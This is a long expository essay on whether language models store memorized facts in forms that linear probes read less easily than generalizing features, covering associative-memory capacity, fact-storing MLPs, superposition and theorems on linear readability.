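# Are memorized facts stored in less linearly readable forms than generalizing features?

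## The question and the argument behind it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, and whatever the network has learned is stored in the weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To predict well, it needs regularities that carry over to new sentences, such as subject-verb agreement, and many particular facts. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) opens with the example of a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Such a model has presumably stored an association between the man and the sport somewhere among its hundreds of billions of weights.

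The model can't work out that fact from what it knows about other athletes, so it has to memorize it. This raises the question of whether a network stores such facts in a different form from patterns that apply to new inputs, and whether that form is harder to read. Researchers usually read a network's internal activity by training a very simple classifier on it, called a linear probe. Someone checking whether a model has memorized dangerous technical knowledge may well rely on a probe, and one that cannot detect memorized facts would give false reassurance.

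### Weights, hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, which each layer revises. The list for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. A hidden state exists only while the model processes a particular text, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training and are the same for every text.

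Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number the function produces is the output of one neuron.

*Computation in superposition*, a post about a miniature memorization task, describes a hand-built network that recognizes eight famous athletes from a first name and a last name. Each of its six neurons has a list of four athletes. A neuron adds 1 if the first name is on its list, adds 1 if the last name is, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. If the list includes Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning but no one named Jordan, "Babe Ruth" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and "Babe Jordan" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. But "Peyton Ruth", a mismatch of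 two athletes on the list, also gives 1. The network avoids such errors by putting each athlete on three overlapping lists and outputting "famous" only when the neurons' outputs add up to more than 2.5. Peyton Manning's total is 3, while Peyton Ruth's is 2. Because it takes three neurons to recognize an athlete, no single neuron stores the fact that Babe Ruth is famous.

For hidden states the standard picture is one of features and directions. A feature is a property of the input, for instance that the text mentions a cat. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers, and the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

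h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where h is the hidden state, the z's are strengths and the a's are directions. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Only the step from features to hidden state is linear.

A linear probe uses a list of numbers, b. It computes the dot product of b and the hidden state by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For a yes-or-no property, it then compares the total with a threshold. Researchers use a standard procedure to fit b to hidden states from texts whose property they already know, then test it on texts they held back.

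Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, illustrate the arithmetic with two features, "cat" and "happy". In a made-up numerical version, hidden states have two entries, the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 1 and happy at strength 2 has the hidden state (2.2, 1.6). The probe b = (1, −0.75) returns 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, the correct strength for cat. If happy rises to 4, the state becomes (3.4, 3.2), but the probe still returns 3.4 − 2.4 = 1. The strength of happy doesn't affect the result because b is at right angles to the happy direction. This works even though the two feature directions are not at right angles to each other.

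A hidden state can also contain information that no linear probe can extract. Suppose a property holds for the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and fails for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe scores each state by a weighted sum of its entries and checks whether the score is above a threshold. Whatever the weights, the scores of the first two states add up to zero, and so do those of the last two. A threshold below both of the first two scores must be negative, and a threshold above both of the last two must be positive, so no threshold can do both. A nonlinear probe can recover the property by multiplying the two entries, because the product is 1 when the property holds and −1 when it fails.

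### Pure memorization and rules of thumb

In the *Fact Finding* series, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how a language model looks up an athlete's sport, but they did not reach a full explanation. In the fourth post, they asked how fact lookup differs from the other things a network does.

Under its strict definition, a task is pure memorization only if past examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalization task, past examples yield rules that help with unseen cases.

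The team restates this in terms of features. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, describes an input too specifically to help with generalizing. A macrofeature, such as having the first name George, describes an input in general terms that many others share. Macrofeatures can be irrelevant to the task, as the name George mostly is to predicting which sport a person plays. A pure memorization task has no relevant macrofeatures. The post illustrates this with a scatter of points with randomly assigned colours, where the only way to know a point's colour is to have learned that point. If the colours form a checkerboard of clusters, knowing the point's cluster is enough. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, had earlier made much the same distinction in very small networks, between a feature that represents a single training example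 and a "generalizing feature".

From this definition, the Google DeepMind team argues that a network doing pure lookup has no interpretable intermediate steps, because any intermediate step must represent either an irrelevant macrofeature or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on down the list. One can say that it represents "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge + …", but that is only a table of its outputs. The whole network is then a sum of such tables, which training has adjusted until the right answer gets the highest score. A network that classifies a fixed set of images also fits this description, but a neuron there may have a second, more useful description, such as responding to a vertical edge on the left. The team argues that neurons in pure lookup have no such second description. They leave room for other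 kinds of explanation, such as tracing an answer back to the training data that produced it.

A footnote to the post limits the claim to the steps before the network reaches the answer. "Plays basketball" is itself a property that many athletes share, so it is trivially a relevant macrofeature, but the team excludes it because it becomes available only after the lookup. The claim therefore leaves open whether the answer, once computed, is perfectly readable from the hidden state.

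Few real tasks are pure memorization or pure generalization. The team's middle category is memorization with rules of thumb, such as forming English plurals. Adding "s" to a noun is right most of the time, but a speaker has to learn "children" separately. A network that forms plurals may well have a readable feature for the rule, while part of it must still do pure lookup for the exceptions. Memorizing one fact can also make another easier to memorize, even when no rule connects either to its subject. If nearly all the blue points in a dataset are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses, a network can memorize colour and shape together more efficiently than separately. Even recalling which sport an athlete plays is not pure memorization, since the last token of a name alone predicts the sport somewhat better than an uninformed guess.

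Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, give a mathematical model of learning from a mixture of rules and facts. In their linguistic example, "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be memorized. The model's inputs are random vectors, each labeled +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a fixed rule, the sign of the input's dot product with one secret vector. With probability ε, the label is a coin flip, which the model treats as a fact. About half of these random labels agree with the rule by chance. The learner sees the inputs and labels but is not told which labels came from the rule. It is then tested on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels of old ones. During training, the random labels are indistinguishable from noise, and they count as facts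 only because the learner is tested on recalling them.

### Storage, appearance and reading

"How does the network store this fact?" can mean at least three things. It can be about which weights hold the association and how they are arranged. It can be about the hidden state the network produces when the fact comes up. Or it can be about the method used to read out the fact, and whether a dot product is enough or something more elaborate is needed.

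The answers can differ, even in the eight-athlete task. *Computation in superposition* describes a second network that does this task with only two neurons. Each first name gets a score and the matching last name gets the opposite score. For example, Babe gets +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton gets +2 and Manning −2. One neuron applies the ReLU to the sum of the two scores, and the other applies it to the negative of that sum. A famous pair sums to zero, so both neurons output zero. A mismatch activates one of them, so an active neuron is evidence against fame. Two neurons can handle any number of pairs this way, provided no name occurs in more than one pair.

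This network's weights store every pair, as the six-neuron network's do. After the layer runs, however, Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning both appear as the same two zeros, so no probe of any kind could tell from those neurons which athlete the input named. In the six-neuron network, each athlete activates a different set of three neurons, which still identifies the athlete. When the experimenters trained a six-neuron network on the task instead of building one by hand, it used a mix of the two methods.

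A probe can be a single dot product or a sizeable network. *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* points out that the more expressive the probe, the more a positive result reflects the probe rather than the model. Garg and colleagues also distinguish linear representation from linear access, a difference that the phrase "linear representation" tends to hide. In their usage, linear representation means that the hidden state h is a sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. Linear access means that for each feature there is a probe b whose dot product with h is within some small error ε of the feature's true strength z. They show that a hidden state can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second.

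### The argument in five premises

The following argument for expecting memorized facts to be hard to read is a reconstruction. Its steps come from various authors, none of whom seems to have set out the whole argument.

1. A network's capacity is limited.
2. Making an item linearly readable costs capacity, because items interfere with one another.
3. Memorized items are too many, and each is too rarely used, to repay that cost, whereas many later computations reuse a generalizing feature.
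4. So training stores memorized items nonlinearly.
5. So linear probes, and audits that depend on them, miss memorized items.

Premise 1 is the least surprising. Farné and colleagues base it on earlier results showing that a model needs enough parameters before it can memorize arbitrary facts. Henighan and colleagues say that the obvious way to memorize passages of text, giving each passage a neuron that detects it, is extremely inefficient.

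The cat and happy example shows what interference means in premise 2. If we add a third feature, "is a question", with direction (0, 1), the cat probe (1, −0.75) returns −0.75 for a question unrelated to cats or happiness. Changing the probe does not solve the problem, since in two dimensions no useful probe is at right angles to both of the other directions. This interference comes from superposition, Elhage and colleagues' term for storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only nearly at right angles. Each active feature then produces small false readings for several others. A nonlinear reader can remove some of these errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when strengths are never negative, a ReLU removes the negative errors on inactive features. In the example, it turns the false −0.75 into the correct 0.

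Elhage and colleagues argue that linear representation benefits a network because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, which is very useful if many neurons use that feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, says that features tend to receive cleaner directions when they are frequent or important, or when they require low error. The sport of an obscure athlete meets none of these conditions in most texts, and there are very many obscure athletes, which is the reasoning behind premise 3.

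The closest statement of premise 4 may be a reply in the discussion under *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a post by the blogger beren. The reply suggests that a memorized solution can use a nonlinear representation because the network can fit its boundaries exactly around the known data points, while a solution that generalizes needs some smoothness and has to tolerate interference as a result. A related, older idea appears in work on associative memories, systems that store patterns and return them when prompted. *Dense associative memory for pattern recognition* reports that changing the activation function is enough to make a network with one hidden layer represent its data as prototypes (whole stored patterns) instead of features.

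The worry in premise 5 also appears in beren's post, as one possible reason why networks look so linear. People may be able to perceive only linear features, in which case, beren writes, "we just miss all the nonlinear stuff". Audits do depend on linear tools. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a study of unlearning (further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model), cites an earlier method, RMU, whose evaluation attaches a linear probe to intermediate layers and uses its accuracy on multiple-choice questions to measure how much knowledge remains. If premise 4 is true of the knowledge in question, a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or only that it is in a form the probe cannot read.

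The argument uses "capacity" in two senses. In premise 1, it means the number of associations that the weights can hold across all possible texts. In premise 2, it means the number of features that hidden states of a given size can carry in a form that a dot product can still read. Premise 4 follows only if a shortage of capacity in the weights affects capacity in the particular hidden states that a probe receives.

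## How many facts a network's weights can hold

Theorists test premise 1 by studying associative memories, which store pairs of items and return the second when given the first. The simplest is a single weight matrix, and mathematicians have worked out exactly how many facts it can hold. Studying these memories also reveals the form in which a fact is retrieved, which matters more for a probe than the number of facts stored.

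### A memory made of one matrix

A linear associative memory has a vector, called a key, for each item it can look up, and another vector for each possible answer. All of these vectors have d entries. Storing a pair means multiplying every entry of the answer vector by every entry of the key and writing the products in a table with d rows and d columns. This table is the outer product of the two vectors, and the memory is the sum of the tables for all N pairs:

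W = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + … + u_N k_Nᵀ

where the u's are answer vectors and the k's are keys. To look up an item, one multiplies W by its key and takes the dot product of the result with every candidate answer vector. The answer with the highest score wins. A language model finds its most likely next token in the same way, by comparing its final hidden state with one vector for each token in its vocabulary.

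For example, a matrix can store the capitals of three countries using vectors with only two entries. The keys are (0.6, 0.8) for France, (0.8, −0.6) for Japan and (−1, 0) for Egypt. The answer vectors are (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for Tokyo and (−1, 0) for Cairo. The three outer products add up to a matrix with the rows (1.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying it by Japan's key gives (0.8, 1), which scores 1 for Tokyo, 0.8 for Paris and −0.8 for Cairo. Tokyo scores highest, so the answer is correct even though the result isn't exactly Tokyo's vector. The other two lookups also succeed.

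In a larger memory, success depends on chance overlaps between vectors. The theory assumes that all keys and answer vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. The dot product of such a vector with itself is 1. With an unrelated vector it is a random number around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d is 1,000. Multiplying out the sum gives the score of answer m for key j:

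score = sum over all stored pairs i of (u_m · u_i) × (k_i · k_j)

For the right answer, the pair in question contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Every other pair contributes the product of two small random numbers, which has a standard deviation of 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. These contributions are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and N of them add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √N/d. A wrong answer gets the noise without the 1. (It also gets two terms of about 1/√d each, which matter little once N is much larger than d.)

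Let d = 1,000 and N = 10,000. The noise then has a standard deviation of √10,000/1,000 = 0.1. The largest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. For 10,000 wrong answers that is 4.3 standard deviations, so the highest wrong score is about 0.43. The right answer scores 1, give or take 0.1. A typical lookup therefore succeeds easily, even though there are ten times as many facts as dimensions.

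A memory with 10,000 facts has 10,000 chances to fail, and each lookup involves 9,999 comparisons. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate that the chance of even one failure is at most about N² × e^(−d²/4N). For N = 10,000 and d = 1,000, this is 10⁸ × e^(−25), or roughly 0.0014.

### Picking an answer and reproducing one

The vector this memory returns is nevertheless a poor copy of the answer. It equals the right answer vector plus an error, which is the sum of all the other answer vectors, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the current one. In the example, the error is a sum of about 10,000 random vectors with lengths of around 0.03, so its length is about √10 ≈ 3.2, more than three times that of the answer. The lookup still works because the error has no preferred direction. It is spread over 1,000 dimensions,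 so its component along any one candidate answer is only about 3.2/√1,000 ≈ 0.1, the same noise as before.

*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how closely a memory's output matches the stored vector when the memory first converts each key into R features. For N facts with unrelated keys, the cosine of the angle between the output and the stored vector is about 1/√(1 + N/R), where 1 would mean the same direction. Ten facts per feature give a cosine of 0.30. Reaching 0.95 takes about 9.3 features per fact, or 93,000 features for 10,000 facts. When the keys resemble one another, the formula has an additional term for their overlap, which adding features does not reduce.

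A linear memory can hold only d arbitrary facts if its output has to be exactly right. In the example of the three capitals, Egypt's key equals −0.6 times France's key plus −0.8 times Japan's. A matrix that returned exactly Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan would therefore have to return (−0.6, −0.8) for Egypt, whatever Egypt's capital was. In d dimensions, at most d keys can be linearly independent, and the outputs for those keys determine the outputs for all others.

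The classical Hopfield network also has to reproduce whole vectors. It stores patterns of +1s and −1s by summing the outer product of each pattern with itself. It restores a damaged pattern by repeatedly setting each neuron to the sign of a weighted sum of the others. Storage is therefore linear, and the only nonlinearity, the sign function, comes at readout. Such a network holds about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or about 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons, as Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*.

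The 140 Hopfield patterns contain about as much information as the 10,000 facts stored in a linear memory with a matrix of the same size. Each Hopfield pattern consists of 1,000 binary entries, so 140 of them amount to 140,000 bits. Naming one of 10,000 answers takes only log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so the 10,000 facts amount to 133,000 bits. The linear memory holds more facts because far fewer bits have to be recovered for each one.

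*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a network of any design needs at least N log₂ M bits to recall N random associations perfectly, where M is the number of possible answers. The paper's count leaves out the answer vectors. In the example, there are 10,000 answer vectors with 1,000 entries each, which is ten times as many numbers as W contains. Nichani and colleagues treat these vectors as belonging to the network as a whole. This is reasonable for a language model, which uses one vocabulary for everything it predicts, but it means that the capacity of W excludes the answer vectors that a complete memory would need.

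### The exact limit for one matrix

Nichani and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the sum of outer products returns the right answer every time if d² is at least N times a fixed power of log N. Since W has d² weights, its capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. Each weight needs only some multiple of log d bits of precision.

Two groups have since found the exact limit. Barnfield and colleagues proved that, when d is large, some matrix W can store all N facts if d² is greater than 2N ln N, but not if d² is smaller. To prove that no matrix works below the limit, they treat each comparison between a right and a wrong answer as a requirement that W have a positive dot product with a known matrix. They then find positive multipliers for which these known matrices add up to zero. If W met every requirement, the sum of its dot products, weighted by the same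 multipliers, would have to be both positive and zero, which is impossible.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, write the same limit as N ln N/d² = 1/2. They derived it for a simplified problem in which each key has its own separate set of candidate answers. Their rough explanation of the formula starts with random vectors and a matrix chosen independently of them. This matrix ranks the right answer first with probability 1/N, so it gets all N lookups right with probability (1/N)^N = e^(−N ln N). Adjusting the matrix's d² weights can compensate for this low probability until N ln N becomes comparable to d².

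For d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,500 facts, or one fact for every 21 weights. The plain sum of outer products, which needs d² to exceed 8N ln N, fails above about 13,000 facts because its right scores vary widely and the lowest fall below the highest wrong score. Barnfield and colleagues avoid this by using most of the dimensions for the plain sum and reserving a small share to raise the scores of the keys that fail. Training has a similar effect. In the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained, the wrong scores kept their bell curve, while the right scores moved to its upper edge, just far enough to exceed the wrong ones. At the sizes they tested, these matrices stored more facts than the limit allows, because the formula becomes accurate only slowly as N grows.

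Beyond the limit, recall gets worse gradually. Barnfield and colleagues also analyse a looser criterion, under which the right answer only has to rank near the top. Their formula implies that a matrix with d = 1,000 could rank the right answer in the top 1% of candidates for nearly all of about 123,000 keys.

### When many keys share an answer

All these results for linear memories assume that each key has its own answer. This is true of countries and their capitals but not of athletes and their sports, since thousands of athletes play basketball. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity may be as low as d when keys share answers.

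Suppose the memory with d = 1,000 stores the sports of 10,000 athletes, with ten sports assigned at random. About 1,000 of the outer products in W then contain the tennis vector. When the memory looks up a basketball player, u_m · u_i in the formula for the tennis score is exactly 1 for each of these, instead of about 0.03. Each tennis player therefore adds noise of 0.03 to the score for tennis instead of 0.001, and 1,000 of them together add noise of √1,000 × 0.03 ≈ 1. The score for basketball is 1 plus equally large noise from the other basketball players, so at least one of the nine wrong sports usually scores higher and the lookup fails.

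A better matrix than the plain sum can't remove the problem. The score for tennis is the dot product of the tennis vector with Wk, which equals the dot product of the key k with a fixed list of 1,000 numbers. Ten sports need ten such lists, so the answers depend on only 10,000 numbers derived from the million weights. With two sports, the memory reduces to a single linear classifier. Cover's counting theorem implies that such a classifier can fit arbitrary labels to only on the order of d random keys.

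Each of those lists is in effect a linear probe applied to the key, so a linear memory can store the athletes' sports only if linear probes can already separate the keys by sport. When the assignment is arbitrary and there are too many athletes, linear probes can't separate the keys, and the network needs a nonlinear step between the name and the answer.

### What an MLP's nonlinear function adds

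Nichani and colleagues choose the weights of an MLP so that, when its input is a key k, its output is approximately

u₁(k₁ · k)^p + u₂(k₂ · k)^p + … + u_N(k_N · k)^p

This is the linear memory's output with each overlap between keys raised to a power p. A key's overlap with itself stays at 1, while smaller overlaps shrink. With p = 3, a typical overlap of 0.03 becomes about 0.00003. The noise from the 1,000 tennis players falls from about 1 to about 0.004, so the lookup works.

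A finite number of neurons can only approximate this formula, which brings back some noise. By the theorem, m neurons are enough if m × d is at least N times a power of log N. The MLP has 2md weights, so its capacity is again nearly proportional to the number of weights, and no longer depends on how many keys share an answer. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function in place of the usual one. Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU networks on items that each had one of only 32 answers, assigned in a fixed rotation unrelated to the items' random keys. The number of associations the networks could store still grew in proportion to md.

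The nonlinearity is part of how the facts are stored. It acts on the key before the second matrix supplies the answer vectors, and the answer is still read out linearly. When the noise is small, the dot product with the tennis vector is about 1 for tennis players and about 0 for everyone else. An athlete's sport may therefore be impossible to read linearly from the hidden state that enters the MLP but easy to read from the one that leaves it. So a shortage of weights does not by itself make the answer hard to probe.

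*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this description fits any MLP. The MLP's first half turns the key into a list of neuron outputs, and its second matrix acts as a linear associative memory whose keys are those lists. The paper proves that this matrix equals a sum of outer products over stored examples, after a correction for correlations among the neurons. The proof uses the MLP's own outputs as the stored answers, so it holds whether or not the network has learned any facts. It places the nonlinearity in the first half but does not determine how many facts the MLP can hold.

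### MLPs built to hold facts

One way to measure how many facts a network's weights can hold is to build an MLP that stores them. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build one from an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, which contains the nonlinear function, maps each key to a short code for its answer. The decoder is a single matrix that expands the code to a vector with d entries, and the chosen answer is the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with that vector.

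Each entry of the code takes about two weights per fact, so an encoder that had to produce all 1,000 entries of an answer vector exactly would need about 2,000 weights per fact. A much shorter code is enough because the result only has to score highest for the right answer. A random projection can keep the answers distinguishable with a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of the number of answers. Storing F facts then takes a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible growth rate if each weight holds a fixed number of bits.

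The size of MLP needed to store a set of facts also depends on how tightly the answer vectors cluster. Dugan and colleagues measure this with decodability, which is low when some answers are hard to tell apart. Decodability predicted the required size very well, both for MLPs they constructed and for ones trained by gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights). Answer vectors in a language model are far from random, so the model may store far fewer facts per weight than it could if they pointed in random directions.

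The constructed MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the construction of Nichani and colleagues, and their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as that of trained MLPs. But trained MLPs were still about 20 times smaller. Garcia and colleagues later narrowed the gap to between 6 and 10 times with a construction whose neurons each multiply two weighted sums of the key. Gradient descent therefore produces networks that store the facts in fewer weights than either construction, but neither paper identifies how those networks do it.

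The rest of a network may be unable to use a fact that an MLP stores. In both papers, a small transformer had to find one key among meaningless tokens and pass it to an MLP that stored the answer. The transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, delivers a slightly distorted key. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP that stored every fact correctly could still fail in this setting unless it scored right answers above wrong ones by a clear margin. Dugan and colleagues could increase capacity by spacing the answer vectors further apart, but this made the output more sensitive to small changes in the key, and transformers had more trouble using the stored facts.

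These experiments also required changes to the transformer. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a blog post by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues about the same work, explains that they removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and froze parts of the attention mechanism so that it could not store facts. An unmodified transformer can store facts in its attention weights too. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random combinations of subject, relation and answer, and found that the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights. On a set of 1,024 facts, attention weights and MLP weights could substitute for each other. Both groups cite earlier measurements of trained language models that found the same growth rate. Premise 1 is therefore correct, and the limit on stored facts is close to what information theory allows.

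### Dense associative memories

Dense associative memories, which descend from the Hopfield network, also raise overlaps to a power. Each stored pattern influences the state of every neuron, and its influence rises steeply with how well it matches the network's current state. Agliari and colleagues trace how this raised capacity. Connecting neurons in groups of p, instead of pairs, lets a network store a number of patterns proportional to the number of neurons to the power p − 1. If a pattern's influence instead rises exponentially with its match, the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

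One exponential version weights each pattern by e^(n(m−1)), where n is the number of neurons and m is the pattern's overlap with the cue. With 1,000 neurons, a perfect match has weight 1, while an unrelated pattern with a chance overlap of 0.03 has weight e^(−970). Even a huge number of unrelated patterns therefore have less combined weight than the right one. The system stores the patterns unchanged and applies the exponential only when it compares them with a cue, so the nonlinearity is in the readout.

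This capacity is enormous only relative to the number of neurons. The system has to store each pattern, or an equivalent set of connections, so the stored data grows with the number of patterns. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish memories that keep individual items from memories that compress them all into a fixed-size matrix. A dense memory therefore doesn't show that a weight can hold more facts than the linear theory allows. The nearest equivalent in an MLP would be to give each fact its own neuron, which Garcia and colleagues describe as an inefficient use of weights.

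Agliari and colleagues extended the exponential version to pairs in which the cue and answer are different objects, and many cues may share an answer. Their system made almost no errors when recalling stored pairs of immune receptors and the molecules they bind. It did much worse on receptors it had not stored, though still better than chance. Such exact recall doesn't require a rule that carries over to new cases.

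### Many labels in one weight

Some deep networks can hold many more facts than they have weights. Nichani and colleagues cite constructions, including one by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir from 2021, that memorize N arbitrary labels with about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, that is about 100 weights. But each weight needs about √N bits of precision, also 100 here, so the total is still about 10,000 bits.

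The binary digits of one such weight hold the labels for a whole group of inputs. The network has to select the right weight for an input and then extract the right digit from it, which takes several nonlinear layers. The readout is therefore nonlinear, which in this case greatly limits a linear probe. Between selection and extraction, a hidden state contains a single number with 100 labels among its digits. A linear probe on that number can only check whether it lies above or below a threshold, so it can't read the fiftieth digit, which flips many times as the number increases.

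If language models stored facts this way, premise 4 would hold for the layers between selection and extraction. Nichani and colleagues call the constructions unwieldy and say that networks can't learn them when weights have limited precision. Language models work well with as few as eight bits per weight, which is too few to store 100 labels in a single weight.

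## What it costs to make a feature linearly readable

The number of weights limits how many facts a network can store, but a probe reads the hidden state, which has only a few thousand entries to carry everything the network has computed about the current token. According to premise 2, linear readability uses up some of this room, and according to premise 3, memorized items don't justify using it. Several recent theorems quantify how much room linear readability requires.

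### Linear representation and linear access

Garg and colleagues write both ideas as matrix equations. Let m be the number of features, z the list of their strengths, and A a matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Linear representation is then

h = Az

which is the earlier sum of directions in compact form. If the columns of a second matrix, B, are the probes, multiplying Bᵀ by the hidden state gives all m readings at once. Linear access means that

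BᵀAz ≈ z

with every reading within ε of the true strength. This has to hold for every z that has strengths between −1 and 1 and at most k nonzero entries. The limit k reflects the fact that any one text expresses only a few of all possible concepts.

With a nonlinear decoder, a hidden state whose number of dimensions, d, is some multiple of k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Among all the z that could have produced the hidden state, the standard decoder picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Because it solves for all the features together, it can trace a false reading to the features that caused it. A linear probe can't do this because it applies the same weights to every hidden state.

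Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at most a constant multiple of k² log m dimensions and at least a constant multiple of (k²/log k) log(m/k). Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many active features (k) require ten times as many dimensions with a nonlinear decoder and a hundred times as many with linear probes. The total number of features (m) matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the upper bounds for linear and nonlinear decoding are both proportional to log m when only one feature is active at a time.

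Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. They estimate that nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding needs 20,000, and a typical hidden state has 4,096. But they get these figures by setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. Also, for these values of k and m, the lower bound for graded strengths applies only to error tolerances above 2.2, which are useless when no strength exceeds 1. The example shows how the two requirements grow, but not whether a real model with 4,096 dimensions has too few.

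Adding a ReLU to each probe doesn't help much. If a ReLU's output separates a feature's on and off cases, a threshold on the raw score does too. Garg and colleagues proved nearly the same lower bound for this on-or-off setting, where a probe only has to score above a threshold when its feature is on.

A linear classifier can detect whether a feature is on even when a linear prediction of its strength is poor. This resolves an apparent conflict with a small example in *Feature Superposition*, where two on-off features share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1, so the hidden state is h = z₁ − z₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) return both strengths correctly unless both features are on, whereas the best linear prediction of either strength explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. To predict z₁ correctly, a linear function would have to output 0 both when nothing is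 on and when only the second feature is on, yet output 1 when only the first is on, which is impossible. But checking whether h is above 0.5 detects the first feature exactly as well as ReLU(h) does.

### Why the cost grows with the square of k

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Every entry of A is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flip, and each feature's direction also serves as its probe. A reading then equals the feature's true strength plus an error from each other active feature, proportional to the overlap between that feature's direction and the probe. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, the errors from k features can't add up to more than ε. A given pair of directions exceeds this limit with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2k²). There are about m²/2 pairs, so all of them are likely to stay within the limit once d exceeds about 4k² ln m/ε². Random overlaps shrink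 only as 1/√d, so keeping them below ε/k requires d to grow as k².

The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of A and B, so it can't be proved by showing that some feature directions must overlap. A probe only needs to have little overlap with the directions of *other* features. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, all the probes are nearly parallel, and each feature direction is almost at right angles to its own probe, yet every reading is accurate. They add one long vector to every feature direction and a different one, nearly at right angles to it, to every probe.

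Those overlaps are the entries of BᵀA, an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if d is too low, some probe must respond to some other feature by more than ε/k.

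One such response is harmless, and the proof requires k of them from the same probe. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and connections, then gives a minimum number of interfering pairs overall. This minimum is high enough that at least one probe must respond too strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so a text that activates exactly those k features produces a false reading above ε.

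### Worst-case and typical inputs

The lower bound comes from one unlucky combination of features, which the model may never encounter. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that, with random directions, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to read a set of k active features, fixed in advance, accurately with high probability. The k is no longer squared because errors from unrelated directions partly cancel, as in the linear memory, so k errors of about 1/√d typically add up to √k/√d instead of k/√d.

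Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every combination, including the one in which all the errors line up. Vompa's guarantee allows some combinations to fail, provided that any particular one is unlikely to be among them. Without noise, the readings of all m features are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

Vompa compared a closely related estimate of the failure rate with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. The estimate was close to the observed rate when failures were rare.

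Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, and trained directions are not random. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so a network may give them similar directions. When one is active, the reading for the other then rises too. This is harmless in most texts, but it could make a probe wrongly detect "December" in a text about Christmas in July.

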